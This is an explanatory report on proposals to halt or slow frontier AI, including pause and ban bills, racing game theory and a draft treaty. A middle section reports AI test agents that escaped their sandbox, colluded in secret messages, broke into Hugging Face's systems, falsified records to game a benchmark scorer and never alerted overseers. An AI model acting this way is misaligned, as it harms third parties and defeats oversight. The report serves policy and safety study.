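# Proposals to stop or slow advanced AI, and why critics say they are failing

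## What it would mean to stop AI, and why it is hard

Since 2023 scientists, campaigners and legislators have proposed ways to stop or slow the development of the most capable artificial intelligence, and in 2026 the heads of some AI companies joined them. The proposals range from a permanent ban to a requirement to report accidents. All of them concern frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and Meta.

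The words "stop", "pause" and "slow down" cover at least four different aims, though people who discuss these proposals often use the words interchangeably. A person can consistently support one aim and oppose the rest.

### Ban, pause, pacing and oversight

A ban is a legal prohibition on building a class of AI system, either permanently or until developers meet stated conditions. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill on 3 September 2026 that would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call outright for such a ban.

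A pause is a temporary stop to training more capable models. Sanders had asked for one in August, in a letter to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. "Stop building machines that humans cannot control," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). Anyone who proposes a pause has to say what would end it. The September bill, which includes both a pause and a ban, would stop advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The ban would remain after the pause ended.

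Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his plan, companies would keep training new models but take enough time over each one to make it safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

Oversight is the power of someone outside a company to inspect its work and require changes. It need not slow AI development. For example, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the general-purpose models that pose the widest risks to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two days, but a developer can file such a report without delaying the training of its next model. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the European Commission had received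 one from OpenAI about a German wiki that the company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, step by step) had hijacked.

The aims differ in how much they would let the best available model improve over the next year. A pause would keep it at today's level. Pacing would let it improve, but by less than it otherwise would have. A ban on superintelligence would let it improve up to a legal limit, and oversight alone would let it improve as fast as its developer could manage. In practice, the aims can also be combined. Amodei's plan for pacing begins with oversight by evaluators who have continuing, employee-like access to each company, because without them no rival or government could tell whether a company was keeping to the agreed pace.

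### Terms on which the rules depend

Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A ban needs a definition that courts can apply, and its wording affects which systems are illegal. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching people across a broad range of tasks is a lower standard than outperforming them at nearly all tasks, and regulators could reasonably disagree over whether some models of late 2026 already meet it.

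Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly for this reason. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. Writing code is only part of research, so the figure does not show that the process can run without people. But if each model shortens the work of building the next, a law that takes two years to pass may come several model generations too late.

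Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or fragment of a word in the training text). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Many rules use training compute as a threshold because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it is only a rough proxy for capability, because better training methods get more out of the same number of operations.

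Compute also matters to enforcement, because frontier training depends on very large numbers of physical chips from one particular supply chain, and governments can count and control them. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, considers this a significant source of leverage for restraining AI development.

### Why a developer that fears the race still runs it

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios, they acknowledged in the petition that no single company could realistically slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". People who think a race is dangerous can keep running it without being foolish or dishonest, as a small example shows.

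Suppose two companies, A and B, must each choose whether to slow down or race. The payoffs below are made up for illustration, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A by one point whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by slowing together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

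An agreement can change the result only if breaking it carries a penalty. Let *p* be the chance that an inspector catches a company that secretly races, and let *F* be the size of the penalty. Cheating on a partner that keeps its word is then worth 4 − *pF* on average, while keeping the agreement is worth 3, so mutual slowing holds only if *pF* is at least 1. If the inspector catches half of all cheats, the penalty must be at least 2, and if the inspector catches a tenth, it must be at least 10. Without a penalty, the agreement fails even if the inspector catches everyone. The penalty could be a fine, but losing a licence or a large customer would also count if the loss were large enough. If *pF* is greater than 1, slowing is the better choice even for a company that expects its rival to cheat, because racing too would be worth less than the 1 it would get by slowing alone.

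Now suppose both companies expect disaster, for instance because they think the winner would lose control of what it had built. Each now values winning the race at 2 instead of 4. If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and only 2 by racing, so mutual slowing holds without penalties. But if B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing, so mutual racing holds as well. The outcome then depends on what each company expects the other to do. If A thinks that B will slow with probability *q*, slowing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*) to A on average, and racing is worth 2. A should slow only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that B will slow.

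Both companies have to change their minds for this to work. If A fears disaster and B does not, B still gains by racing, whatever A does. A can see that, so it races too.

Carlsmith makes a similar argument about two countries, again with invented numbers. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. You do better to rush if your rival is rushing, but if it is holding back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, and it is hard to see what prize would be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Carlsmith argues that people who assume a prisoner's dilemma may bring about the race they fear, since a government that is sure its rival will cheat has no reason to hold back. He accepts that the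 real situation could be worse than either game, because a single player who does not believe in the danger will rush regardless.

The example also suggests why a slowdown is easier to arrange within one country than between several. A national government can inspect and punish companies. Carlsmith thinks it natural for a state to require proof of safety from AI developers that is at least as detailed as what it requires for nuclear power or commercial flight. No body has comparable power over states. Treaties and international inspectorates exist, but governments have to agree to them and keep honouring them.

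### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

How much a developer values winning depends on how likely it thinks disaster is, and in July 2026 many people in the industry revised their estimates of that risk. That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The event prompted most of the proposals made that autumn.

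OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, to measure how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the test on isolated virtual computers, with weaker safeguards than it applies to its public products, because it wanted to see what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model that it did not intend to release.

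*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Roughly 700 of these later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face logged about 17,600 separate actions, most of which failed, as Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

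OpenAI was slow to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose they were. On 17 July OpenAI got in touch as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's internal alarm went off on 19 July, and the next day staff found evidence that the agents were theirs. The company said so publicly on 21 July. Forlini (2026) drew this sequence from OpenAI's technical report and concluded, in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the company's monitoring had been inadequate.

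The harm was limited. Hugging Face's first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the models the company hosts for the public. Its later reconstruction, described in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, showed that the agents had reached five customer datasets, an internal database and a few code repositories. They also obtained permission to alter code, though Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped. OpenAI's models also used four accounts on other companies' services and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters before OpenAI stopped them. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. A wider review then found less serious cases, and by late September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties,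 according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026).

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept answers they had not earned. Early press accounts said the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, but within hours the agents already had a method of producing an answer to any task. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

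The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was wrong and outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active in the main phase joined in. Some took steps likely to make them fail their own task in order to get information for the group. According to Basu (2026), in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained entries that agents had falsified to mislead the scorer, all of them apparently small trials. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

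The investigators took no payment from OpenAI and spent six days on its premises with about 1,300 unredacted records. They traced a random sample of messages back to their senders and concluded that the records covered well over 95% of the relevant message traffic, so the figures for scale are fairly secure. The account of motives is less secure because the team had far too much material to read and gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that was responsible for about 5% of the activity under investigation. The team caught these agents in a number of errors and could not rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI also chose the period, agreed the seven questions in advance and could remove non-public information from the text. The investigation did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so OpenAI's own report remains the main source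 on both.

In that report and the accompanying post, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It admitted that one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, and that the people who handled a related security problem in early July had not understood what this meant. It locked away the research model and paused part of its training. It now requires automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools in training or testing. After the most severe alerts, staff must halt the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

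Better monitoring at one company may not be enough. Cotra told Axios, for *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that securing test environments was by itself a "losing battle", because agents would be much more capable in six months. She called for uniformly enforced rules for every developer. Amodei similarly feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm with the same tendencies and greater abilities could be capable of taking over the entire internet, potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident alone cannot establish his judgement, because it was a single test under unusual conditions, with reduced safeguards and very large computing budgets. When OpenAI reran the test with ChatGPT's instructions and controls, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

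### Two starting points

Some people think the risk justifies a stop. They argue that developers do not understand their systems well enough to keep making them more powerful, and that a mistake with a sufficiently capable system might be impossible to undo. Sen. Bernie Sanders cited the OpenAI incident in his August letter, which his office released, and noted that Anthropic and Meta had since reported models escaping their control as well. Carlsmith, who has doubts about many practical schemes for restraint, says that if people admit humanity might survive only by slowing down but still refuse to consider it, their plan for that case is "to die".

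Others focus on the harm a stop would do. Amodei, who favours pacing, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. On that estimate, each year of delay would also harm people who could have been cured. He also thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could have learned little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available. A stop would also put money at risk, since roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios. Meanwhile, Chinese developers, who publish models that anyone can download, are closing the gap with American companies. People who raise these objections expect that if the United States stopped alone, Chinese developers would go on to build the most capable systems, and American regulators would have no say in how they did it.

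## Petitions and bills to ban superintelligence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable public model, about a week earlier. The signatories called on all AI labs "to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by every key developer. If the companies did not act quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Senator Bernie Sanders later copied the passage into the findings of a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

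More than 1,000 people in business and research signed. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office named Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among them in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

No major developer stopped. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time, but Anthropic released Claude 2 that July and Google released Gemini in December. Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, that year and had released a model by November. The signatories had not proposed any inspections or penalties, so a company that stopped could not be sure that its rivals would too. In terms of the two-company example above, the chance of detection and the penalty were both zero.

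Amodei's objection that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little about controlling stronger models is reasonable for laboratory research. It is weaker against the signatories' other proposals, because labs and outside experts could have started agreeing on shared safety protocols, and governments could have started setting up regulators and auditors, without stronger models. Six months would have been a short time for this work, though, and in asking for "at least" that long, the signatories did not specify what would happen if the protocols were not ready.

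### The 2025 statement and the turn to legislators

The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" with no time limit. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. The 2023 letter had used a particular model, GPT-4, as its threshold, while the new statement used a level of ability that no company had yet reached. A developer could therefore sign it without giving up anything it was then selling.

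Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the researchers who laid the foundations of modern AI, signed the statement. So did Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of 2025. A coalition this varied can agree on a ban more easily than on a regulator, because its members would want the regulator to do very different things.

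The statement is a few lines long and leaves the hard questions to lawmakers. Nobody is responsible for declaring a scientific consensus, and researchers disagree widely about how dangerous superintelligence would be. Scientists would also have to agree that a system is controllable before anyone had built one, based only on theory and experiments on weaker systems. Supporters can answer that nuclear reactor designers already have to show that a plant is safe before they may load fuel, but those designers work from well-tested physics, and nobody has an equivalent theory of how a trained model will behave. With present knowledge, the first condition would probably keep the prohibition in force for a long time, which many signatories would consider the right result.

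Petitions are not binding, and campaigners have put more of their effort into persuading legislators. Staff at ControlAI, a non-profit that began in London, write to individual members of Parliament, ask for a short meeting, explain why prominent researchers think AI could cause human extinction, and then ask the member to support a public statement. They had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians by May 2025, and more than 100 had backed the campaign by that December. ControlAI has since used the same method in other countries.

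The approach addresses a real problem, since most legislators have never heard the argument from anyone who would answer their questions. However, the number of supporters may overstate political support for a ban. The British supporters include members of the House of Lords, who are unelected, and their statement asks for binding rules on the most powerful systems, which is milder than a ban. Signing a statement is also much less politically risky than voting against a government.

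Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported in September that both Britain and the United States had bills to ban superintelligent AI. A British ban would matter mostly because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. Most of the other leading developers are American, so the American bill would have a much larger effect.

### A moratorium on data centres

Sanders first tried to slow AI with a bill to ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States. He introduced the bill, S. 4214, in March 2026 and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers any site that draws more than 20 megawatts, if its equipment can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or uses liquid cooling. Ordinary office server rooms fall well below those power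 levels.

The moratorium has no end date and would last until Congress had passed laws under which the federal government approves AI products before release, workers share in the gains from AI, and new data centres do not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change. The laws would also have to let local communities refuse a data centre, and one of them would have to say expressly that the moratorium was over. The Secretary of Energy could inspect sites and issue subpoenas.

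From the day it became law, the bill would also require the Commerce Department to block exports of chips and servers for AI use to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country has such laws, so this would cut off most of the world, including American allies, from American AI hardware.

A data centre is much easier to find than a training run, because it needs planning permission and a lot of electricity. But the moratorium would leave existing centres running, so companies could keep training new models in them, and the best models would keep improving until developers ran short of chips. The bill also ties AI safety to union jobs and utility bills. This attracts supporters who have never worried about superintelligence, but it adds conditions that have nothing to do with whether a model is safe.

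### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

The September bill applies to the models themselves. Sanders and Casar introduced it on 23 September, almost three weeks after announcing it, and changed its definition of superintelligence in between. Their first summary covered systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. The introduced version covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). A system that only equals people could have been illegal under the first wording, but would be legal under the second unless it violated another provision. The change could affect models such as Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the announcement. According to Axios, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to count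 as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as a person.

Under a separate test for catastrophe, the bill also treats a system as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, however poorly it does other things. In the earlier summary, Sanders and Casar gave overthrowing or undermining the American government as an example of disempowerment.

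Congress could repeal the permanent ban, as it can any law, but the bill has nothing like the two conditions in the 2025 statement.

The pause would cover a wider class of systems. It would stop work on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The model in the earlier example, with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would fall just below the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it over. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the sponsors' threshold is close to the 2023 letter's.

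Many companies, not only the largest, could afford to reach that figure. One of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard processor for AI, might average 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training. Ten thousand of them would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ a second and pass 10²⁵ in about 29 days. These companies' training runs would stop along with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The threshold would also allow more capable models as training methods improved. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halved every year, then after three years a model trained just under the threshold would be as capable as one trained today with eight times the compute.

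The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Neither step has a deadline, and new regulators are slow. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau didn't open until a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. A similar timetable would halt frontier training for two and a half years. The president could also prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving lenient rules.

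After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would submit its plans before development and obtain final approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A board of scientific experts would advise the department. The department's staff would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as defeating a shutdown command or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. They would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Destroying a model means deleting every copy of its parameters, which is feasible if they have stayed on one company's servers but practically impossible once the company has published them for download.

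The sponsors propose up to 20 years in prison for anyone who breaks or tries to evade these rules, a penalty they compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what they call the corporate death penalty, meaning that a court could order its dissolution (Ganglani 2026, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). In terms of the earlier example, the penalty *F* is so large that even a small chance of being caught should deter an American company, but only if executives believe a court would impose it. A judge might hesitate to dissolve a company that employs thousands of people and runs services that hospitals and banks depend on. The penalties would also have no effect on developers in countries where American prosecutors have no reach, so the bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls.

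### Whether a theorem-proving model would be illegal

Suppose a company has a model that can prove famous theorems but fails at some tasks an office assistant does easily. Whether the ban covers it depends on how the department compares a model with people.

Proving theorems is only one kind of work, so excelling at it could not by itself make the model superior in most domains. The department would need to list domains or tasks and choose the people to measure the model against. Suppose it chooses 100 tasks, and the model outperforms a typical adult at 80, a trained professional at 45, and the best specialists at 15. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible for a model with uneven abilities.

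| Human standard | Tasks on which the model does better | "Most" tasks, as introduced | "A broad range" of tasks, as first announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | 80 | Banned | Banned |
| Trained professional | 45 | Legal | Probably banned |
| Best specialist | 15 | Legal | Arguable |

The same model is therefore legal or illegal depending on a choice that the phrase "human cognitive performance" does not settle. The result also depends on how the department lists the tasks. If it broke office work into 40 tasks and counted mathematics as one, a model that was weak at office work would look much less superhuman than it would on a list with many kinds of mathematics. The phrase "domains or tasks" is also ambiguous, since a model might outperform humans at most tasks while those tasks all belonged to a few domains.

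Another problem with the catastrophe test is that evaluators can't let a model try to disempower humanity to find out whether it is able to. They would have to infer the answer from smaller tests, such as tests of its skill at hacking or designing pathogens. They would also have to decide what counts as one system, because thousands of copies of a model working together may be dangerous even if a single copy is harmless. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face as a large group. If the department tested copies one by one, it could approve a model that is dangerous only in large groups.

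The department would make the first decision, on the advice of its board, and a developer that disagreed could go to court. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, rather than defer to an agency's reading, so a federal court would probably have the final word on "most domains or tasks". In a criminal case, prosecutors would have to persuade a jury beyond reasonable doubt, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak on this point, because inspectors can measure how far someone has enriched uranium but there is no agreed way to measure superintelligence.

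For the first year or more, before the department exists, the compute threshold would largely determine which work had to stop. Work on any model above 10²⁵ operations would stop regardless of what the model could do, so the definition would matter little.

### Precursors

The part of the bill most likely to apply to existing models covers what the sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Casar listed the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, the ability to deceive humans, and the ability of a system to modify its own functions. Roll Call described the bill as banning systems with these traits, but Stan, working from the sponsors' summary, called the ability to self-modify a warning sign for officials to watch for. The documents that the sponsors released on 3 September also differed on systems able to defeat shutdown commands. In the announcement,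 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders included them among the systems that the bill would ban, but according to the summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of that ability.

Which reading is right matters a great deal to developers. If a precursor is a warning sign, a model that deceives people gets closer inspection. If it is grounds for a ban, many current models could be banned, because the agents OpenAI tested in July falsified records to mislead an automated scorer, and other language models have misled people in experiments. Del Schlangen made this objection in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), arguing that AI already in use has the banned traits "by its sponsors' own account". The sponsors' announcement lends support to this, since it justified the ban by citing agents that had exchanged secret messages and worked together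 to break OpenAI's restrictions.

Ganglani, a technology blogger, starts from the opposite view, that no model on the market meets the definition of superintelligence. He thinks the bill therefore makes enforcement a matter of forecasting. He cites a set of benchmark results that he maintains himself and observes that the best models still fail at tasks a competent intern can do. Such failures are a poor test of the bill's wording, since a system could beat people at most tasks and still fail at some. But he and Schlangen can both be right, because they are discussing different clauses.

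Ganglani's stronger point is that self-improvement comes in degrees. Engineers have long used software that tests different training settings and keeps the best, which he counts as a weak form of AI self-improvement. Coding agents that write and rewrite their own tests go somewhat further. A rule against any system that can modify its own functions might cover all of this, while a company could easily satisfy a rule only against self-improvement without human help by having an employee click a button. The department would have to choose a rule between these two, probably based on how much of the research people still do.

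### Arguments over the bill

Casar has responded to criticism that the bill overreaches by saying that it would not pause all AI systems and that he is excited about what the technology could do for medicine. The compute threshold partly supports his response, since a small model for reading X-rays would fall far below 10²⁵ operations. But some medical research now relies on general-purpose frontier models, and a pause would hold those back too.

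Another objection is that a pause in one country would let others take the lead. Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry had opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Several company heads have said they would slow down on that condition. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing, and Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries also slowed down. Sanders cited both remarks in the findings of his data-centre bill as evidence that the industry wants restraint. Because neither man offered to stop first, the remarks also support his opponents' argument.

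The sponsors' reply is to pursue an international ban at the same time as an American pause, without making the pause wait for other countries to agree. Under their bill, the new department would work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide, and Sanders urged Trump to raise the subject with Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. In stag hunt terms, stopping first would show China that the United States was serious, but it would also expose the United States to the loss that makes each side reluctant to stop. How much that exposure matters depends on how long the pause lasts, and the bill sets no limit.

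Some people who share the sponsors' fears want a milder law. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that a more measured approach was necessary. Sanders rejects gradual slowing in principle. In a statement quoted by Stan, he compared the industry to a driver racing towards a cliff, who has to "hit the brakes" rather than ease off. His comparison assumes that everybody knows where the danger is, whereas supporters of pacing think that nobody knows how far off it is and that a slower approach would let researchers find out.

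Other critics consider the whole subject a distraction. They argue that talk of an AI apocalypse is advertising for the industry, as Axios noted, and that legislators should deal with the harm AI is doing to people now. Sanders raised both kinds of concern in a Senate speech around the start of December, citing jobs, privacy and children's emotional well-being alongside extinction, according to Giella, in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

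In the same speech he conceded that the fears of leading experts might prove misplaced and said that he "would rather be safe than sorry". He compared AI companies to a toy manufacturer whose product had injured children and to a restaurant that had made its customers ill, either of which the authorities would investigate or close. Those businesses had already caused harm, whereas the case against superintelligence rests on possible future harm, so the approval of new medicines is a closer parallel. Regulators require proof that a medicine is safe before it is sold, and accept that some patients will wait longer for drugs that work. A permanent ban is stricter, because no proof of safety could lift it.

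Some people who build these systems support the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should play such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the present course would most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Their support weakens the charge that only outsiders who do not understand the technology want a ban, though a few signatures are not evidence of what most employees think.

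### Public opinion and the bill's prospects

The Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults alongside its 2025 statement. In it, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be built until it was shown to be safe and controllable, or should never be built. About 5% wanted development to go ahead as fast as possible. The 64% includes both people who would accept superintelligence under those conditions and people who would never accept it, and only the second group clearly supports a permanent ban. The institute was also campaigning on the issue it surveyed.

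In a more recent Politico poll, about two in three Americans said there was at least a "moderate" risk of advanced AI destroying humanity, Giella reported. This finding does not measure support for a ban, because people who see a moderate risk can still disagree about what to do. Opposition to data centres has had more effect in elections. Gallup found that 70% of Americans opposed having one built in their area, nearly half of them strongly, and in the November midterms voters passed 46 of 47 measures to restrict data centres. Sanders called that "an unmistakable message", but the results are harder to interpret than he suggested, because a voter may object to the noise, the water use or the electricity bill and have no opinion about superintelligence.

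Opposition to data centres has nevertheless united politicians who agree on little else, such as Sanders and Bannon. Both attended a conference on AI legislation in Washington in September.

That has not yet given Sanders and Casar a majority. Fortune reported in September that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, where members had struggled to agree on much less sweeping rules. That week Trump, who uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" the technology and that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". If he vetoed the bill, overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In his speech around the start of December, Sanders was still asking colleagues to help him pass a pause and a ban. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will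 lapse, and he and Casar would have to reintroduce it.

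## A treaty to halt development, and the talks between governments

The Sanders–Casar bill would stop only the developers that American courts can reach. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer to catch up within a couple of years.

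In November 2025, four staff members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a draft treaty of 15 articles, with a commentary on each. MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in a book that year that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The draft came out a few weeks after the Statement on Superintelligence and includes the rules and provisions for inspectors that the statement left out. The drafters offer it as an example for negotiators to change, and concede that no government was then ready to sign it.

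### Limits on training

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is similar to the catastrophe test in the Sanders–Casar bill. Inspectors would seldom have to apply it, because under Article II they must assume that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

The limits depend on training compute. Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would first have to disclose its code, data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing, on site, after checking that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Each country's companies would thus have to show their training code to the other country's officials. Above 10²⁴, training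 would be illegal, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The treaty's ceiling is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. Training the example model with 100 billion parameters, which took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be legal under the bill but illegal under the treaty. So would training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the ceiling. Companies could keep running these models but could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further. The treaty sets the limits low to leave a margin for better training methods.

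An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members, and both would have to agree to every decision. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work. In an emergency the director-general could change the training limits alone, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

### Registering and watching chips

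Article V covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Governments would have 120 days to find these groups, move them into declared facilities and enter them in a register. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work, but they would need approval to move them and supervision to destroy them, even if they were broken. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

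Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory. The industry is concentrated enough to make this practical. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. But China's own chip industry is growing, and Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty that China led. The authors point out that Taiwan, though not a party to the nuclear treaty, already accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and they suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

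Inside a declared facility, inspectors would have to distinguish training models from running finished ones. They could install cameras, measure power use and repeat samples of the declared work to check that the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips, because current training methods need much faster connections than running a finished model does. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

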